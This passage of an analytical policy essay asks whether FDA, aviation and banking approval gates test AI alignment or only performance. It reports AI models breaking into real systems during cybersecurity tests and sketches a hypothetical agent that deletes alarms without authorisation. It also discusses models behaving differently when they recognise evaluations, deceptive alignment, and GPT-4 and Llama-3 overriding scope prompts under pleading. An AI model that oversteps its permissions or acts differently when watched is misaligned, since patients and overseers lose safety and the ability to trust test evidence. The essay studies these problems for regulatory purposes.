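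The FDA's regulation on new submissions applies to a device that is "about to be" significantly changed, which assumes that the maker knows about the change beforehand. The agency's quality rules partly fill this gap. Since February 2026, they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard under which device makers should, where applicable, get suppliers to agree in writing to notify them of relevant changes. But the supplier of a general-purpose model may not know which changes are relevant to insulin. Once the maker discovers the swap, it has to assess the new model and, if it could significantly affect safety, seek clearance or go back to the old one.

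The FDA has asked for comments on this problem. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering several levels of control, from a record in the maker's own files to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect. Prior authorisation would work only if the supplier kept the old model running until the FDA authorised the new one.

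This overnight swap would be illegal on board an aircraft, because every version of the software has a part number and an operator may install only versions approved for that aircraft. The maintenance tool is on the ground, where a supplier could change it remotely. Suppose an engine disc has a limit of 20,000 flights and its record shows 19,400. If the tool misreads that as 14,400, the firm could leave the disc in the engine 5,000 flights too long. Employees should catch the mistake if they check every figure. If the firm relies on the tool's qualification instead, it should stop relying on the tool until it has tested the new model, because the qualification evidence concerns the old one.

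With 200,000 loans a year and one income figure for each, about 200 figures would be wrong, and the bank might never notice. The average income of applicants would hardly change, so an index of the applicant mix would not reveal the errors, and 200 loans are too few to visibly affect the default rate. SR 26-2 does not cover the language model.

None of the US rules for these three products requires the supplier to retest anything. Each customer has to find the same fault separately, and the first to find it has no general duty to warn the others.

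### The cost of monthly retesting

If the supplier updates its model every month, the product's maker needs new evidence 12 times a year. The table applies the rule of three to a device whose answers only a clinician can judge, assuming that grading one conversation takes five minutes and a clinician costs $150 an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations per update, with no failures | Clinician hours per month | Cost per year |
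|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | $45,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | $450,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | $4.5 million |

A large company could manage the testing in the second row, but a start-up might not. The testing in the third row would occupy about 16 clinicians full time. These figures are minimums, because a test that allows no failures will also reject many good versions.

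Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version gets through. If every monthly version failed in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, each would have a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-case test. The chance that at least one passed during the year would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. To bring that down to 5%, the maker would need about 5,500 cases for each update.

A maker can save work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and examining only the answers that differ. The two versions of Fibresolve disagreed on 10 of 300 patients. This method works well for software that answers yes or no, but two versions of a chatbot will word nearly every answer differently, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

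Product design can save more on retesting. The insulin app's maker could keep 5,500 recordings of spoken glucose readings with known values, and a computer could check the new model's answers against them in minutes. A language model restricted to tasks like this is much cheaper to retest than one that gives patients open-ended advice.

### Pinning, notice and re-benchmarking

Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, advises device makers to negotiate version pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers. Under version pinning, the supplier keeps providing the same version of the model until the customer chooses to switch, so the insulin app would have stayed on the old model that night. Hall Render recommends similar contract terms, along with audit rights and a plan for when something goes wrong.

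Pinning works only as long as the supplier keeps the old version available. A supplier that retires old models after a year would force the maker to switch to a newer one, even if the maker hadn't finished testing it. The pinned version also keeps its known faults, including any security weaknesses. The supplier might also change the filters or hidden instructions around a pinned model. A maker that runs a model with published weights on its own servers avoids this dependence on the supplier, but has to maintain and secure the model itself.

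Notice from the supplier gives the maker time to test if it comes early enough. The maker in the middle row of the cost table needs 250 hours of clinicians' time, so a week's warning would be of little use to a small team. Whether the maker gets notice also depends on what the supplier counts as a change. A supplier might announce a new model but not a small adjustment that makes answers shorter, even though shorter answers could leave out the instruction to confirm a glucose reading. The FDA's proposed master files could record a supplier's promise to give notice, but suppliers would not have to file them.

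Re-benchmarking means repeating the tests from the original approval and comparing the new results with the old. The FDA suggests using the premarket assessment as the baseline, which would prevent small declines from accumulating across versions. Innolitics has proposed running a test every night to catch suppliers that change a model without notice.

A nightly test is better at detecting that a model has changed than at showing whether it has become dangerous. A model that gets 1 in 1,000 spoken readings wrong has only a 26% chance of making an error in a test of 300. Repeating the same recordings the next night may not help, because a model that gets them right once will probably do so again. The maker would have to add new recordings and keep some of them off the supplier's servers until they were needed, in case the supplier used them for training.

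Re-benchmarking also repeats any gaps in the original tests. If those tests did not cover whether the X-ray software could cancel appointments, rerunning them would not reveal that it had started doing so after an update.

A maker that detects a bad update still needs a fallback. Regulation 156 requires one for cars in case an update fails to install, and Fibresolve keeps its original model for patients with missing data. The insulin app could return to manual entry of glucose readings, since its dose calculator does not need the language model. A product whose language model makes the decisions would have to shut down until the supplier restored the old version or the maker tested the new one.

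## Which AI systems never reach a gate?

Much of the AI people consult about their health never reaches the FDA. Some of it falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, and some meets the definition but the agency has chosen not to review it for now. Makers can also design a product to avoid review, and some AI systems fail inside the company that built them, where no sector regulator monitors them. Nobody knows the total, because the FDA's lists don't include software outside the device definition. In other sectors, US bank guidance excludes generative AI, and EASA would let some ground tools skip approval if people fully verify their output.

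### Software for clinicians

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), they are software for running a healthcare facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, transferring or displaying device data, and giving clinicians certain limited advice.

The exclusion for advice to clinicians matters most for AI. It has four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

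1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or a continuous stream of glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

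The chest X-ray software from the earlier example fails the first condition. Suppose a second program reads the radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a proposed diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such a program if it follows clinical guidelines and a clinician reviews and finalises the draft. An error in either program could delay a patient's treatment, but a doctor can check a proposed diagnosis against written findings much more easily than against an image.

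Software for urgent decisions still counts as a medical device, because a clinician in a hurry has little time to check the advice and is more likely to trust it too much. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can therefore avoid review, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA has not said where between these two cases the cutoff lies.

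In January 2026, the FDA loosened its 2022 guidance, which had treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance added conditions not in the statute. The FDA now tolerates a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate. It gives examples, such as recommending one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, but no general test of what is appropriate.

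The maker is the first to apply this condition, and applying it requires the medical judgement that a review would have checked. If the software omits a second suitable antibiotic, its maker may believe there is only one. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies and think the FDA was often too strict with low-risk software, still question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They note that the agency can withdraw this tolerance, because such programs still fail the third condition. The FDA can also issue a formal order to bring excluded software back under review if that software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

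The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing their data, methods and validation results in plain language. A doctor could therefore learn more about an exempt program than the public record contains about many cleared devices, but nobody at the FDA checks the description before the program is sold. Bass, Berry & Sims adds that companies with nearly identical products may disagree about whether they are selling a device. In July 2026 the FDA asked the public how excluded software affects patient safety, for a report that the Cures Act requires every two years.

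### Wellness products

The Cures Act excludes software for a healthy lifestyle only if it is unrelated to a disease, but the FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products exempts more products from review. The agency had warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood pressure feature was a device because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that under the policy as revised in January 2026, a non-invasive product may estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if its maker intends it solely for wellness and makes no disease claims, and if the product does not guide medical treatment.

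Suppose such a wristband shows a reading of 165/100, high enough to need a doctor's attention. The product may say that seeing a professional could help, but it may not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. The restriction prevents the product from making a diagnosis, but it also means users aren't told why they should make an appointment.

This category already includes generative AI. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a feature in 2024 that turns users' readings into personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need a premarket submission.

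### General chatbots

The exclusion for clinical advice does not cover software that advises patients, which the FDA regards as a device. General chatbots avoid the gate because their makers do not offer them for a medical purpose. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, similarly says in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if somebody adapts it for medicine. An app offered for a medical purpose could therefore be a device while a general chatbot that uses the same model and gives the same answer about chest pain is not.

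Many people talk about their mental health with chatbots that the FDA has not reviewed for that use. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to Steptoe. At an advisory committee meeting, the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

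In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 could stay outside the definition of a medical device when told to. The details and figures here come from their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024).

They first told each model that it was an unauthorised support tool in a doctor's office. It could help a professional decide but must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care, and next about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they posed as an intern who did not know what to do and pleaded with the model. They ran each of five medical scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each type of request.

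| Request | Device-like answers, GPT-4 | Device-like answers, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 (100%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Plea from an "intern" | 20 of 25 (80%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

In four of the preventive-care runs, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal.

The instruction failed in emergencies, where wrong advice can do the most harm, but a refusal could be harmful too. Someone whose friend has stopped breathing after an overdose needs to be told to give naloxone, which is standard advice for bystanders. The researchers note that the FDA has no category for software that helps bystanders. They judged all the models' advice clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their table. It lists "give aspirin" as Llama-3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose.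 Aspirin treats neither the allergic reaction nor the overdose, and it could make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

The models date from May 2024, and 25 answers are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Device-like output does not by itself make a chatbot a device in law, because that depends on its intended use. Under its 2026 policy, the FDA might tolerate some single recommendations for less urgent problems, but it still treats software for emergencies as a device.

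*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that the public increasingly uses general models for clinical decisions, even though these models carry disclaimers against such use. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices.

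This would make a product's legal status depend on what it does, whatever its maker claims. The main difficulty is deciding what to test. A general chatbot has no stated task or patient group to judge it against, and its maker could not validate it for every illness a user might mention. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA might authorise "generalized" decision support, or approve the company instead of each product, but they admit that nobody knows how best to assess anything so broad. Ostermann and colleagues' proposal seems practical for a companion app that holds regular therapy sessions, but much less so for an assistant that answers an occasional question about a rash.

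For now, states and courts are handling the problem. Steptoe's lawyers report that Illinois and Rhode Island have banned AI-provided therapy, and that Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed psychiatrists. About a dozen lawsuits over suicides and other mental-health harms linked to ChatGPT are before a court in San Francisco. Neither lawsuits nor bans can replace an approval gate, because a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and a ban gives a maker no way to prove that its product is safe.

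### The TEMPO waiver

The FDA can also let a product it does regard as a device go to patients without authorisation, as in TEMPO, a pilot that opened to applicants in January 2026. TEMPO is linked to ACCESS, a payment model in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. ACCESS rewards providers for improving the health of patients with chronic conditions.

FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires a maker to be based in the United States and its device to support outpatient care under a clinician's supervision without posing a potential for serious risk. The FDA then agrees not to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation. Makers may also ask it to waive the rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, they collect and report data on how the device performs, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.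 This arrangement applies only to care under ACCESS, so a maker needs ordinary permission to sell the same device elsewhere for the same purpose.

The FDA plans to admit about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health) lists the participants as of 21 August 2026.

| Maker | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Helps screen for diabetes and improve blood sugar control |
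| Cadence | HypertensionOS | Helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medicines |
| Limbic | Unpacked | Delivers talking therapy through an AI voice agent |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application | Supports adults in treatment for depression or anxiety |

Cadence and Limbic use generative AI. Limbic's agent holds 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Clinicians review each patient's sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. Limbic's chief executive says the company submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies. The service is only for Medicare beneficiaries in ACCESS with significant depression or anxiety, a far smaller group than the 34 million beneficiaries Fierce Healthcare says the pilot could reach.

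TEMPO therefore has an entry check, but it is lighter than clearance. Makers may need to show that a device is adequately safe and can reasonably be expected to help. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for these uses. After entry, participants have to do more than most makers of cleared devices, who have no general duty to keep measuring performance.

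How much the FDA learns will depend on how the data collection is designed. Many people with depression improve over a few months without treatment, so simply comparing patients before and after therapy would count some of that improvement as an effect of the software. The FDA suggests that applicants propose performance goals and a statistical plan, but its list does not mention a comparison group.

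### Narrow claims and narrow designs

A lawyer at Honigman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies are building administrative tools or tools that follow established guidelines while they wait for the FDA to explain what it will require.

Keeping an AI model out of the regulated decision can be good engineering. UpDoc's fixed dosing formula, for example, limits the harm that a language model in the app could do, and the product still went through review. A gate that leads makers to choose such designs is working as intended, even if the FDA never examines the model closely.

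A maker evades the gate if it changes a product's description without changing the danger. For example, two companies might sell assistants that help doctors choose medicines. The first assistant lists the suitable drugs beside the guideline passages that support them, and the doctor picks one. The second names a single drug, adds the words "for your consideration", and is sold to clinics where doctors have ten seconds to decide. Both companies can claim that the doctor is in charge, but only the first assistant gives the doctor a realistic chance to disagree.

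Weissman and colleagues prompted the models to stay within a narrow intended use, and GPT-4 ignored the prompt in every emergency. A company that limits its chatbot only through a prompt or a label has therefore given little evidence that the chatbot will stay within those limits. The company would have a stronger case if its software could display only passages from approved guidelines.

An update can also turn an exempt product into a medical device. Bass, Berry & Sims warn that new features which analyse data, predict risk or suggest a diagnosis may bring the product under the FDA's authority. For example, an app that forwards home blood pressure readings to a clinic might later start to flag the patients most likely to have a stroke. The maker has to notice that the new feature needs review, but it has a commercial incentive not to check carefully.

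### Failures inside AI companies

Sector gates examine products, but an AI model can cause trouble while its developer is still testing it. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

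The models left their permitted scope, which an alignment requirement should address, but no sector gate applied. Nobody had submitted the models for a medical, aviation or banking task, so there was no intended use to compare their behaviour with. If a model had entered a bank's systems, the bank's supervisor could have asked about the bank's own security, but the supervisor has no authority over the company that ran the test. If a device maker later built on the same model, the FDA would assess the finished product. The agency might learn of the earlier incident only from the news, or from a master file if the model's developer chose to submit one.

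General AI law may apply at an earlier stage than sector approval rules. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. But The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

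## Do the gates test for alignment or only for performance?

The gates mostly test performance. Each requires someone to state what a system is for, and regulators have begun to write requirements for scope and human override, but few of these are binding yet. None of the gates appears to check whether a model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing.

### Seven properties at three gates

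The table covers US medical device rules, European aviation rules and US bank guidance. "Required" means a product cannot properly pass the gate without the evidence. "Proposed" means a regulator has asked for the evidence in a non-binding draft, discussion paper or guidance document. "Absent" means no rule or proposal seems to name the property.

| Property | Medical devices | Aviation | Banking |
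|---|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose | Required: intended use | Required: intended function | Proposed: a statement of purpose |
| Staying in scope | Proposed: tests that push the device outside its task | Proposed: detecting when the system has left its operational domain | Proposed: documented limits on what an agent may do |
| Calibrated honesty | Proposed: tests of confidence and deferral | Proposed: explanations that include the system's limits | Proposed: comparing predictions with outcomes |
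| Human override | Proposed: human checkpoints before irreversible steps | Proposed: override at any time (already required for autopilots) | Proposed: staff who can step in or suspend the system |
| Robustness to new conditions | Proposed: reworded inputs, different patient groups | Required: working across the aircraft's operating conditions | Proposed: tests on later data, monitoring as markets change |
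| No unauthorised action | Proposed: tests of how agents plan and act | Required: analysis of functions that act when they should not | Proposed: controls against unauthorised actions |
| Same behaviour in tests as in use | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The banking column has no "required" entries because the guidance is advisory. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the text of SR 26-2, recommends that development begin with a clear statement of purpose, but a bank that skips this step breaks no rule. SR 26-2 also does not cover agents, so the entries on scope, override and unauthorised action come from the OCC's framework for its examiners. One of its six pillars covers controls that may prevent "unauthorized, inappropriate, or unsafe actions", one of the most direct descriptions of the alignment problem any regulator has given.

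Banks are probably the best of the three sectors at calibration, even though nobody requires it of them. A bank that predicts a 6% default rate and then counts the defaults is measuring calibration directly. But this only works for models that output a probability, and it doesn't show whether a chatbot invents an answer to a customer's question.

For medical devices, the FDA states that its discussion paper is not meant to communicate proposed or final expectations. A reviewer can already ask about scope or override for a particular device. UpDoc's insulin app has dose limits and a lock for unfamiliar symptoms, though no general rule required them.

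Aviation's three requirements come from general rules that predate machine learning. Equipment must perform its intended function in the conditions the aircraft will meet, and the safety assessment must consider functions that activate when they should not, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. These rules are harder to apply to learned software. EASA's AI-specific requirements are still in concept papers and a proposed amendment, although the agency can impose them on individual projects.

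The EU AI Act will require override and robustness for credit models from December 2027, and for medical devices from August 2028 if the Act still applies to them directly.

### Alignment in a bounded task

There is a good argument that the gates test for alignment, or something close to it, under other names. An insulin app needs to keep to the clinician's plan, flag glucose readings that make no sense, hand over to a person when a symptom is outside the plan, and stop when told to. Strong evidence on those four points would cover nearly everything a patient could want from an "aligned" insulin app, because alignment in a task this narrow consists of deferral, override and limits on scope, and doesn't require the app to understand human values.

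To approve a product for a purpose, someone also has to write that purpose down. A general chatbot has no stated task, so testers may reasonably disagree about whether its odd behavior is a failure. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC's framework, a bank may also link an agent's documented limits to the person who owns the system.

Reviewers can notice that a goal is the wrong one if it is written down. For example, if the stated purpose of software that sorts heart monitor alarms on a hospital ward is to reduce the number nurses have to deal with, it could achieve this by silencing alarms. The goal "Show nurses every alarm, with the most urgent first" rules this out. Much alignment research is about this gap between what people ask for and what they want, and a competent reviewer can sometimes close it by rewording the goal.

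The reviewer has to see the problem, though, and the FAA did not see the one in the requirements for MCAS.

### An agent that removes alarms

Suppose a developer sells an alarm-sorting agent in three versions, which sort heart-monitor alarms for nurses, cockpit warnings for pilots, and fraud alerts for a bank's investigators. Each version has to put the most urgent item first in 99% of cases, and each does. But the agent can also edit the list, and without authorisation it begins to remove the items it ranks lowest.

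The accuracy score stays at 99% because the test checks only which item comes first. If the hospital version removes 200 of the 1,000 alarms it receives each day, and 1 in 500 of the removed alarms is a real emergency, the nurses will miss an emergency every two and a half days on average.

In the hospital, a hazard analysis could catch the fault before release. The maker would list "an alarm never reaches a nurse" as a hazard, require that every alarm stay on the list, and test this by counting alarms in and out. The FDA already expects this kind of analysis, but it works only if someone thinks of the hazard. The tests of scope and agentic behaviour that the FDA is considering would check for the fault more directly. A shadow deployment would also reveal it if the maker recorded every command the agent tried to send, not just its rankings. After release, the FDA would probably hear of the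 problem only if a hospital traced a patient's injury to an alarm that nobody saw, which is hard to do when the alarm is missing from the list.

In the cockpit, the safety assessment should catch the fault. Engineers have to work out what would happen if a warning disappeared without the crew's knowledge. Losing some warnings this way would be hazardous or catastrophic, and EASA does not at first intend to accept machine learning where a failure could have such effects. The maker could still let a neural network choose the order of the warnings while conventional code, which engineers can trace line by line, displayed them all. If the fault got through, the maker could find it in service by comparing the warnings the aircraft's sensors triggered with those the pilots saw. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after deployment.

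The bank has the fewest obligations, because SR 26-2 doesn't cover the agent. A bank that followed the OCC's framework would have listed the agent's permitted actions before deployment, and if the only action listed was "rank alerts", its engineers would have had a reason to give the agent read-only access. A security review might have led to the same result, because Morrison Foerster notes that banks may treat an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, the set of openings an intruder could use. But the bank could decline to do either. After release, it could check whether removed alerts had later turned out to be fraud. If it didn't, it would learn about the fraud when customers reported missing money.

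Aviation is therefore the most likely of the three sectors to stop this agent before it does harm, because only aviation both requires an analysis of this type of failure and restricts the technology when the failure would be severe enough.

### Function and disposition

In all three versions, the developer could easily solve the problem by removing the agent's ability to edit the list. That would make the product safe but leave the model unchanged, so the model would still tend to tidy up things that nobody asked it to touch.

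A sector gate tests a product's function, meaning what it does for particular users in a particular setting. A disposition, by contrast, is how a model tends to behave across many settings, including untested ones. Under the FDA's discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, reviewers would judge the finished device and "not the foundation model standing alone". Covington expects the agency to keep applying its ordinary safety and effectiveness standards to generative AI, and those standards also concern the device.

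Testing the product rather than the model is the right choice for the patient, because the product is what can hurt her. A model's tendencies may also matter little in a product that gives it no way to act on them. But a model that tends to overstep its authority could be correctly approved in a hundred such products. The maker of a new product that can send prescriptions would learn almost nothing from those approvals about how the model will use that power.

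Restricting the function also becomes harder as the task grows. An agent that can take five different actions and works in six steps has 15,625 possible sequences, and a computer could try every one. With 50 possible actions, there are more than 15 billion. An agent that can use a web browser has far more, and no one can write a complete list of what it must not do. The maker then relies on the model to recognise and avoid actions outside its purpose, so the safety of the function depends on the model's disposition, which the gate was not designed to test.

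The gates therefore provide more evidence about task reliability than about the other two meanings of alignment that Jha and colleagues distinguish. They provide almost none about one of these, takeover avoidance, which depends almost entirely on a system's disposition.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An infusion pump delivers the same dose whether or not an inspector is watching. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier language models can often tell whether they are in an evaluation or in real use. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way it would in real use, but a reviewer who has only the test results can't tell whether it did.

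Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity the reviewer is missing. If P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is its rate in conditions like ordinary use, the evaluation differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

An average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in test-like and realistic cases. If one model behaves properly in every test-like case and in no realistic case, and another behaves properly half the time in both, each scores 50% on an even mix of cases. Running more cases of the same mix makes that score more precise but doesn't make the two models easier to tell apart.

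How much this weakens a maker's evidence depends on what the maker claims. A test in which a device detects a stroke shows that it can do so, at least under those conditions. A claim that it fails in 1% of cases is weaker, because the figure may be different on the ward. Claims that a bad behaviour stays below some limit are weakened most, if the model can hold that behaviour back. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%, so it seems to pass. Other evidence suggests that test conditions suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points. The rate in use would then be 25%, two and a half times the limit.

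The same reasoning applies to the rule of three. If the alarm agent goes through 3,000 simulated alarms without removing any, its maker can claim a removal rate below 1 in 1,000 for simulated alarms. To extend the claim to a real ward, the maker needs a separate reason to think that the agent treats real alarms the same way as simulated ones.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. A maker could then fail a product that would have been safe. In an unpleasant variant of this problem, Claude models broke into systems during cybersecurity tests and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

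Most products that go through the gates today, such as dosing formulas, credit scorecards and networks that find runways in images, cannot detect that they are being tested, although they may still perform worse on unfamiliar data. Test detection becomes a problem with language models and the agents built on them, for which regulators have the least settled rules.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, some kinds of premarket evidence should be more reliable than others. A benchmark of invented emergencies is probably the easiest to recognise. Shadow deployment uses live cases, so it contains fewer clues, although an agent might notice that its actions have no effect. The FDA ranks shadow deployment second from the bottom of its five confirmation methods for rigour and patient exposure, but it may deserve a higher rank for a model that reacts to tests.

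The most direct remedy is to measure the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that gives a model the same tasks in test-like and realistic conditions and scores both the same way. The monitoring the FDA is considering could supply much of the data, because the maker would have benchmark results and a sample of real conversations reviewed by clinicians. Suppose a device gives unsafe answers in 1% of benchmark conversations and 2% of real ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, the maker would need about 2,300 conversations of each kind. A team grading 100 real conversations a day would have enough in a little over three weeks.

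That comparison comes after release, when patients have already received the answers. It is also difficult for rare events, because clinicians may wait years to see how a device handles a real case of an unusual poisoning. Until then they have only staged cases. Makers could at least state what they tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

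### Safety cases

Aviation has never relied on tests alone, even for software that cannot tell when it is being tested. Engineers in several dangerous industries combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Since about 2024, AI researchers have used it to argue that advanced models are safe, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

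Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the safety argument lost something important when it was borrowed for AI. The AI version usually begins when the model is finished. The developer looks for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, finds none (or adds safeguards), and concludes that the model is safe to deploy. An aerospace engineer would find this odd. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions their designers made throughout development, and the absence of crashes during tests is only part of the argument.

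The two fields also differ in which harms they count. One influential AI paper covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Safety engineers start with anything that could cause harm, then assess how likely and how severe the harm is. Feakins and colleagues ask at what point a badly specified goal would become a hazard under the AI paper's definition. The alarm agent could harm patients one at a time for years without meeting that definition.

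Another criticism is that one published template for AI safety cases rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without arguing why the evidence supports it. This omission matters a great deal if models can recognise tests. "The agent removed no alarms in 3,000 simulations" supports "the agent will remove no alarms on the ward" only if the agent behaves the same way in both. If developers have to write out the argument, they and their reviewers will see that this step is missing.

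Feakins and colleagues sketch what they would do instead for two hazards. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. Their argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each needs supporting evidence. Developers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful, and then a named person or organisation decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The sketch is an illustration, not a finished safety case for a real model. They concede that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not work well for general-purpose AI, and that developers of frontier models lack the established regulations from which other engineers derive their safety requirements. A company selling to hospitals or aircraft makers does have such regulations, so the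 method may suit AI products that need sector approval better than the models underneath them.

Safety cases also have a bad history. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft must be safe after 30 years of service. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence about risk instead of building a case that their model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of that evidence, collected from the start of development. They are right about how the method should work, but a company that needs approval quickly has a strong incentive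 to assume its model is safe and then look for evidence to support that.

A careful maker could write a safety case for the alarm agent that avoids the question of disposition. The main claim would be that every alarm reaches a nurse. The maker would support it by showing that the software has no command for removing an alarm, that conventional code counts the alarms in and out, and that nurses can open the full list at any time. None of this depends on how the model behaves when it detects no sign of testing. But wards are noisy and most alarms are false, so a hospital may well want an agent that silences the false ones. The maker would then have to claim that the agent silences only those, and could support that claim only by observing the model's behavior.

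## Should alignment requirements be attached to sector gates?

Regulators have good reason to attach some alignment requirements to sector gates, mainly those about what a product may do and who can stop it. The case for using the gates to improve the foundation models these products are built on is weaker, because it depends on AI suppliers changing their models to suit customers in regulated sectors. The suppliers' published terms show little sign of that.

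### The leverage argument

The argument for using the gates this way has three steps:

1. A gate controls entry to a valuable market. For example, a company cannot sell most diagnostic software in the United States without the FDA's permission.
2. Product makers pass the gate's demands to their suppliers by contract. If the FDA wanted proof that a device stays within scope, a maker that built on a foundation model would ask the supplier for test results, stable versions and notice of changes.
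3. The supplier then meets those demands for all its customers, because running one version of a model is cheaper than running two.

If every step works, a rule written for medical devices also improves the chatbot a student uses for homework. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar mechanism between countries, which she named the Brussels effect. Some companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper.

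Gates have power over product makers, at least in medicine and aviation, but it is less clear that the market is valuable enough to influence a model supplier. Suppose 100 device makers each spend $1 million a year with a supplier whose annual revenue is $50 billion. Together they provide 0.2% of that revenue. The supplier might answer their questionnaires, but it probably wouldn't delay a new model for everyone else. Banks are likely to spend much more, but US model risk guidance excludes generative AI, so banks have fewer official demands to pass on to the supplier.

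### Supplier contracts

Suppliers' published standard terms mostly place responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which a new agreement replaced in January 2026, made customers solely responsible for checking that outputs were accurate and appropriate for their use. OpenAI provided its services "as is" and capped its liability for most claims at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $200,000 a year on a model for its insulin app could usually have recovered at most $200,000 from OpenAI, even if the model had harmed many patients.

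Notice of changes is also limited. Under an agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI may update its services periodically and promises to notify the customer if an update materially reduces the services' functionality. The overnight replacement in the earlier example might not have required notice, because the new model was better on most tests.

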